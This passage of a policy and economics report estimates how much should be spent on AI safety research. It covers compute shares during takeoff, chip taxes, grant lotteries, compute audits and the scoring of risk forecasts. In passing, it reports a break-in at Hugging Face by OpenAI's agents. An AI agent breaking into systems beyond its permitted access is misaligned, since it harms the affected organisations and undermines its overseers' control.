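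The answer also depends on how quickly extra AI services become less valuable to customers. Gan assumes their value rises with the square root of quantity. If it rises with the fourth root, the threshold is above 100 percent, so capability research should always pay. If it rises with the three-quarters power, the threshold is 43 percent, and customers should pay even if they can't use more compute later.

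### Testing Gan's assumptions

The fall in risk depends even more on assumptions about danger and learning. The table compares the starting split with a constant safety share of 14.5 percent.

| Assumption | Risk at the starting split | Risk with more safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87% | 77% |
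| Learning depends on the amount of compute, not the share | 59% | 35% |
| A quarter of the final state risk continues afterwards | 96% | 85% |
| All of the final state risk continues afterwards | 99.98% | 99% |

The baseline assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues undiminished after that point, extra safety research during those 18 months barely helps.

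The baseline rate of learning is also very optimistic compared with the halving costs used earlier. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If the current $3.7 billion a year halved the danger every eight months, the halving cost would be about $2.5 billion, a quarter of the lowest value in the earlier table. Using $2.5 billion in the central case lowers the optimum from $63 billion to about $8 billion a year. The comparison is rough because Gan describes a future period in which labs have much more compute and AI does much of the research.

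Gan assumes an 11.5 percent limit on lost services and finds the best use of that sacrifice. His 14.8 percent is therefore not an optimal share in the sense used here, which would also require finding how large the sacrifice should be. Tripling the limit lowers the risk from 51 to 36 percent without slowing capability research. Anyone who accepted these figures and the usual value of a statistical life would want a limit well above 11.5 percent. Cutting extinction risk by 0.011 percentage points, a thousandth of the fall from 25 to 14 percent, would be worth about $240 billion to Americans. By comparison, Anthropic earns about $12 billion in two months at its third-quarter rate.

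### Why the best share changes over time

In Gan's model, safety's share should be high early and then fall relative to customers' share. The earlier the lab gains safety knowledge, the more of the danger that knowledge protects against, from nearly all of it at the start to very little in the last month. Customers also lose fewer useful services when the lab diverts a percentage point of its compute early, because it has less compute and its models are worse. In the baseline, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls by at least 10 percent a month while the lab is free to adjust both.

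A rising ratio could instead be best if safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves. Experiments on today's models may reveal little about later ones, and more capable AI could do more of the research. In Gan's model, this requires the productivity of safety research to rise more than threefold over the takeoff period.

AI Futures Project also puts more weight on the later stages. It points out that a constant limit on capability research adds most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather slow down late, when mistakes are more dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment. The two views are partly compatible, since a lab could do more safety research early and slow capability research late. But Gan finds that when capability research should be cut, cutting it near the start helps most, because this delays every later stage and gives knowledge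 more time to build up.

Any share that changes over time needs to be measured often. Larsen and Dean suggest that labs publish how they divide their compute every two weeks. An annual report would be of little use in a takeoff that lasts 18 months.

### Slowing down instead of spending more

Slowing capability research can partly substitute for a larger safety budget, because it gives safety researchers more time before dangerous systems arrive. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes "pacing" AI as moving compute and talent away from the riskiest automated AI research and toward serving customers, building applications, and making further automation safer. This kind of slowdown doesn't have to reduce the use of AI or stop fast progress.

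In Gan's model, halving capability research's share of compute initially slows that research by 29 percent, because its speed depends on the square root of compute. The takeoff period lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. Even if safety's share doesn't increase, the extra 4.1 months of learning lower the hazard from the final systems by 30 percent. People also spend longer living with systems that are already dangerous, which offsets some of that gain.

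The value of the extra time depends on whether learning requires spending. If only spending reduces risk and the halving cost is $100 billion, another year at $3.7 billion removes 2.5 percent of the remaining mitigable risk. At Gan's baseline rate, a year of learning reduces later hazard by 64 percent. Someone who thinks researchers learn a lot by watching AI in ordinary use should therefore value a slowdown more than someone who thinks progress depends on expensive experiments.

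Slowing down also has drawbacks that a research grant does not. It delays medical advances and other benefits of better AI, and rivals abroad may not slow down. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, which limits how much time the United States could gain by acting alone.

### Taxing chips to fund safety research

A tax on AI chips could both slow capability research and pay for safety research. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI, for these purposes. Gilson reports that Jones describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, since each expects the others to keep racing even if it slows down. A tax on every lab would not put any of them behind the others.

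Raising the central estimate of $60 billion a year from $1 trillion of investment in chips and data centres would take a fairly low tax of 6 percent. If chips make up half of that investment, a tax on chips alone would have to be 12 percent, and somewhat higher if buyers bought fewer as a result. Raising the high estimate of $496 billion would take a tax of about 100 percent on chips, even if nobody bought fewer.

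Economist Brian Albrecht argues that a compute tax is a bad way to raise money because taxing something companies use to produce other goods discourages more useful production than a broader tax would. Bayesian Investor's *compute tax* (2026) accepts that this loss would be significant but defends the tax as an emergency source of revenue, in case AI takes many jobs and other taxes can't raise enough.

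Albrecht's objection is weaker if capability research harms people who don't pay for it. If each dollar of research causes 20 cents of expected harm, a 20-cent tax on each dollar would make labs account for that harm, and discouraging some of the research would be a benefit. But a chip tax falls equally on a hospital reading scans, a lab testing its safety methods and a lab training a more dangerous model. The five largest labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so much of a worldwide tax would fall on companies that do no frontier research.

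A government could refund the tax on audited safety research, though auditors would face the same difficulty in separating it from capability research. It could also require labs to contribute compute instead of money. Under the minimum AI Futures Project proposes, a lab could donate compute to outside safety nonprofits, which would give independent researchers the chips they need for large experiments without a new tax.

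## Designing studies that would narrow the range

Experiments costing a few million dollars could show how much useful safety research extra money buys, and other studies could narrow the estimates of current spending and spillovers. The chance of human extinction is much harder to study.

### Which input to study first

The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when people learn a fact before deciding. We can calculate this value for the halving cost in the central case, where removing the mitigable risk is worth $8.25 trillion. Suppose the halving cost is equally likely to be $100 billion or $1 trillion.

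1. If it is $100 billion, the best budget is $584 billion over ten years. Research and the remaining harm together cost society $728 billion.
2. If it is $1 trillion, the best budget is $2.5 trillion and the total cost is $3.96 trillion.
3. A government that learned the halving cost in advance would face an average total cost of $2.34 trillion.
4. A government that didn't know would do best to spend $1.5 trillion, for an average total cost of $2.96 trillion.
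5. Learning the halving cost is therefore worth about $615 billion.

The table repeats the calculation for two other inputs, keeping the rest of the central case unchanged. The calculation for current spending assumes that the government must decide how much to add to what everyone else spends.

| Uncertain input | Two equally likely cases | Value of knowing which is true |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending | $1.7 billion or $9.2 billion a year | $5 billion |
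| Extinction risk over ten years | 0.1% or 1% | $80 billion |
| Halving cost | $100 billion or $1 trillion | $615 billion |

The ranking can change when more than one input is uncertain. If all four combinations of risk and halving cost are equally likely, learning the risk is worth about $300 billion and learning the halving cost about $240 billion. The halving cost is still the better one to study first, because researchers can run experiments on what research funding achieves but not on extinction.

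A study can be useful without being very accurate. In the original example, one that identified the correct halving cost only 70 percent of the time would still be worth about $118 billion. But a study has value only if it changes what someone does. A government that would never spend more than $10 billion a year should spend all $10 billion whichever halving cost is correct, so it would gain nothing from the study.

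### Howell's energy companies

Funded projects usually do better than rejected ones, partly because reviewers choose the better applicants. In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs*, Howell (2019) separated the effect of the money from the effect of reviewers' selection, using data on more than 4,500 companies that applied for small-business research grants between 1995 and 2013.

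A typical competition had 11 applicants and one or two winners. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many would receive money. A company just above the cut-off should therefore resemble one just below it, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the grant. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Winners of a first grant could then apply for a larger one. Howell measured innovation by counting patents and giving more weight to those that later patents cited.

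| | First grant | Second grant |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum size in 2013 | $150,000 | $1 million |
| Extra citation-weighted patents | About 30 | About 20 |
| Cost of each, at the maximum grant size | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Effect on number of employees | +19% | Not significant |
| Effect on revenue | +15% | Not significant |

The tenfold difference in cost suggests that returns fell steeply, but other things may explain part of it. Too few companies applied for second grants to use the cut-off, so Howell simply compared winners with losers. If the winners were already better companies, the second grant did even less than the table implies. On the other hand, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* reports that almost 40 percent of first-grant winners never applied for a second, and that weaker companies were more likely to apply.

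The first grants did not crowd out private money. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, found that winning one raised a company's chance of receiving venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, concluded that this probably didn't happen because investors treated the grant as a sign of quality.

### Cut-offs and lotteries for safety grants

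A foundation could repeat this study with its own records. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, the 2025 competition that offered $40 million, would be a good candidate if reviewers scored the proposals before anyone set the number of awards. Researchers would need the scores, the identities of rejected applicants and a record of what funded and rejected applicants did next. Few people would have to agree to share their data, since Hazell estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide.

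Projects near the cut-off are the right ones to study because they show the marginal return. But the comparison fails if quality drops sharply there, which could easily happen in a field where, as Favaloro found, few excellent projects are ready to start.

A lottery avoids this problem. Reviewers would fund the best proposals, reject the worst and choose at random among the rest. This design suits small grants such as those in Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), which offers up to $50,000 in credits for training AI models.

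Suppose 160 proposals enter a lottery for 80 grants of $50,000. Two years later, other research groups are using the results of 40 percent of the winning projects and 20 percent of the losing ones, which went ahead with other money or in the researchers' spare time. The $4 million produced 16 extra useful projects, at $250,000 each. A foundation that took credit for all 32 successful winners would put the cost at $125,000 each. A lottery of this size has about an 80 percent chance of detecting such an effect. If grants raised the success rate only from 20 to 30 percent, a lottery would need about 290 grants, costing almost $15 million, to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

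The lottery can also measure crowding out. If winners of a $50,000 grant each raise another $20,000 from other funders, and losers each raise $50,000, the grant has increased a winner's total funding by only $20,000, because other funders have offset 60 percent of it.

AI labs account for most safety spending, and a lab could double the compute for a randomly chosen half of its safety projects for three months. Under Greenblatt's formula, which was designed for capability research, those projects would produce 37 percent more output. If output rose by only 10 percent, proposals that rely on moving chips to safety teams would look much weaker.

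Lotteries can mislead when winners and losers affect each other. The gap between them exaggerates the gain to the field if winners hire researchers away from losers, and understates it if losers learn from what winners publish. *Plausibly Exogenous* (2021), a newsletter about natural experiments, explains how Myers and Lanahan handled a similar problem in energy research. Some states automatically added money to federal grants and others did not, which let the economists look for benefits to companies that received nothing. A government could automatically top up grants in randomly chosen areas of safety research and track everyone who works in them.

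### FTX and the Anthropic listing

The sudden loss or arrival of a large funder can show how a whole field responds to a change in funding, whereas a single grant is too small to do so. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders gave to AI safety groups, collapsed in November 2022. It had been a major source of money for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and supports much of the independent safety research. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, describes the movement as still recovering almost four years later.

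An economist could compare groups that relied on FTX with similar groups that relied on other donors. Suppose the FTX groups lost half their funding and then produced 30 percent less research, while the others produced 5 percent less. The FTX groups' output would have fallen by 26 percent relative to the others, which would mean that each doubling of funding cuts the marginal return by about a third instead of half. If the next dollar now brings four dollars of benefit, the underfunding ratio would be 12 instead of 4.

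The FTX collapse also shows how other funders react when a major donor disappears. If they replaced 60 percent of the lost money, they might also withdraw much of their support when a new donor arrives. But the weeks after the collapse were unusual in other ways. Some recipients feared that creditors would demand their grants back, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which drew new people and money into AI safety.

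Anthropic's stock market listing may provide a shock in the opposite direction. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the company listed in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, and that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Researchers therefore have a few months to record salaries, staff numbers and current projects before much of the money arrives.

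If donations doubled the budget of independent safety research, a study could compare the growth in the number of researchers with the growth in their pay. An 80 percent rise in researchers and a 10 percent rise in pay would show that the field can absorb the money well. If those figures were reversed, most of the new money would have gone into higher salaries. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, could help with the grant data, but the study would also need surveys of pay and staff. To detect whether labs cut their own safety budgets in response, it would need the labs' accounts as well.

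AI share prices complicate the comparison because they tend to rise when AI is improving quickly, which also makes safety work more urgent and researchers more expensive. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on AI valuations, and reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A crash would create the reverse problem. One of the people Chen consulted suggested that safety funding might be worth much less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

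The date when employees may sell their shares is more useful than the share price, because Anthropic's prospects that spring did not determine the date. Nonprofits partly anticipate it, though, and are already preparing to expand, so some of the effect will come beforehand.

### Following a method from lab to lab

The estimate of how much value a developer captures relies on assumed shares. Researchers could replace some of these assumptions with measurements by tracking safety methods from the lab that invented them to the labs that copied them. For each method, they would record when each rival adopted it, how much adoption cost and what losses the method prevented. Published safety reports would supply some of the dates, and confidential interviews with engineers could fill many of the gaps.

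Suppose the monitoring method from the earlier example yields the same benefits every year until it becomes obsolete after five years. Each lab that uses it saves itself $8 million a year and saves the public $7 million. If all four labs adopted it at once, the inventor would receive 13 percent of the total benefit. If the three rivals instead took six months, one year and two years to adopt it, the labs would use the method for a combined 16.5 years rather than 20, and the inventor's share would rise to 16 percent. The underfunding ratio for such research would fall from 7.5 to 6.2.

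If the two slowest rivals never adopted the method, the ratio would fall to 3.6. That would be bad news, because the ratio falls only when fewer people benefit from the research. Paying labs to adopt existing methods might then do more good than funding new ones.

A rival that adopts the method saves the cost of developing its own version if it would otherwise have built one, or avoids the losses the method prevents if it would have gone without. Adding both savings for the same rival and the same period would exaggerate the spillover.

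Researchers studying how labs adopt safety methods should follow a random sample of the methods published in a given year, including those that nobody used. A study that started with famous successes such as RLHF would overstate adoption, because methods become famous by being adopted quickly and widely. Researchers also need to check whether a lab copied a method or discovered it independently. Shared code and staff who changed employers would be useful evidence.

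### Audited compute accounts

Better figures for current spending would mainly change the underfunding ratio, not the budget. The central ratio would rise from 17 to about 25 if audits showed that the four labs other than Anthropic used 0.5 percent of their R&D compute for safety. It would fall to about 10 if the audits showed 6 percent, Anthropic's share in its July week.

Larsen and Dean argue that additional safeguards could limit the error in such accounts to about 6 percent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. They don't think the basic version of their audit is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company could run experiments on chips outside the audit or label capability work as something else. They therefore want companies to publish the accounts where misreporting carries legal penalties, such as financial disclosures, along with an estimated error rate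 and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

Whether an audit with a 6 percent error is useful for measuring safety spending depends on what the 6 percent is a percentage of. The four labs' R&D compute costs about $80 billion a year, and the middle estimate of their safety compute is $1.6 billion. Six percent of the safety figure is about $0.1 billion, but 6 percent of all R&D compute is $4.8 billion, which is as high as the highest current estimate of safety compute. An audit accurate enough to enforce a limit on capability research can therefore be too imprecise to measure a safety budget that is a few percent of the total.

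Economists also need common categories to compare labs. Lifland's proposed separate line for safety R&D would suit them better than Larsen and Dean's "non-capabilities R&D", which can include work unrelated to safety. A further line for work that serves both safety and capabilities would let economists decide how to divide it.

Larsen and Dean published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail. Tools for checking what a data centre is running are also immature. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that tools for verifying an international treaty aren't ready to deploy. A voluntary audit for research could start with less, because auditors could work from a cooperative company's own records.

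### Forecasts with and without extra funding

The most direct way to ask experts about the halving cost is to request two forecasts of the risk, one at current spending and one with more money. For example, a panel might put the ten-year risk of extinction at 1 percent at current spending, half of it mitigable, and then estimate the risk with an extra $100 billion of safety research.

| Risk with the extra $100 billion | Mitigable risk left | Implied halving cost |
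|---|---|---|
| 0.95% | 0.45% | $660 billion |
| 0.90% | 0.40% | $310 billion |
| 0.75% | 0.25% | $100 billion |

Lowering the second forecast from 0.95 to 0.90 percent cuts the implied halving cost by more than half. Few people can judge such small probabilities that precisely, so a panel should also forecast larger and more familiar quantities, such as the number of serious AI incidents.

The question should also ask forecasters what would happen if someone raised safety spending in the world as it is now. Asking how likely a catastrophe is at a given level of spending could mislead, because governments may spend more on safety when AI looks more dangerous. A forecaster could then correctly expect more catastrophes in worlds with high spending, even if the spending reduces the risk in every one of them.

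A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, but researchers must also choose which kind of prediction to reward. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, a 2025 paper, separates rules that reward correct predictions about the cases people observe from rules that reward correct predictions about what each action would cause. In a grant lottery, the two kinds of prediction agree because chance decides who gets the money. Forecasters could predict how each project would do with and without funding, and receive scores within two years.

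Simulations offer another way to score forecasts of a policy's effects. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses a computer strategy game in which players run civilisations. It copies a saved game, makes one change, such as switching a civilisation's government to a republic, and plays on to see what happens. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, on which lower is better and answering 50 percent every time normally earns 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored 0.169 on ordinary forecasts and 0.360 on forecasts about the switch to a republic. Rewording the question without changing the game made almost no difference. Skill at predicting events may therefore be a poor guide to skill at predicting the effects of a policy, although newer models may do better.

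### Scoring forecasts of a catastrophe

Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, because no one would survive to receive the reward. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest instead rewarding forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The forecasting newsletter *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

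Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. Forecasters who used it were about as accurate as those paid for being right, and both groups beat a control group. A second study used it to estimate the effects of different policies, which is closer to what is needed to set a safety budget. The teams gave fairly similar answers, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that nobody could observe the true effects, so the study only demonstrated how the method works. Teams that share a mistaken view of AI could give similar wrong answers.

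A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how hard the results can be to interpret. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports forecasts from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The 20 percent of them who were best at predicting others' forecasts put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4 percent, while the 20 percent who were worst put it at 7 percent. For subject experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. The better predictors may have understood the arguments better. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a typical view has an advantage in this test, whether or not that view is correct.

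Studies could also look for earlier events that would change people's minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, split into a concerned group and a sceptical group. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their forecasts the most.

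In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) measured how informative such questions are. They interviewed 24 experts and forecasters, wrote 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters how each answer would change their estimate of extinction risk. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites, but the best question in the comparison provided only about 6 percent of the maximum possible information. That question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, which is the kind of event safety research is supposed to prevent.

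### What a few years of data can settle

Most of these studies could produce results within about three years, because they measure spending, research output and common accidents. Several important quantities still could not be measured.

| Input | Measurable within about three years | Not measurable by these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending | Safety's share of compute at labs that accept audits | Work that labs hide |
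| Marginal return | Useful results per extra dollar near today's budget | Results per dollar at ten times today's budget |
| Spillovers | Which labs copy a method, how fast and at what saving | Benefits to developers who don't exist yet |
| Halving cost | The cost of halving frequent, observable harms | The cost of halving extinction risk |
| Extinction risk | What forecasters believe and which events would change their minds | The true probability |

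Waiting would not solve the last problem. Suppose someone thinks the ten-year risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent. If humanity survived the ten years, the chance that 1 percent was correct would fall only from 50 to 49.8 percent.

Studies can measure only part of the halving cost, meaning the cost of halving extinction risk. Funding lotteries and adoption studies can show what it costs to produce a safety method that works and that other labs use, and incident records can show whether that method prevents common failures. Estimating the effect on extinction risk still requires a judgement about whether the same methods would work on systems far more capable than today's. Developers can test part of that judgement by predicting how well a safety method will work on the next model before they train it. If those predictions repeatedly fail, the halving cost is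 probably higher than the experiments suggest.
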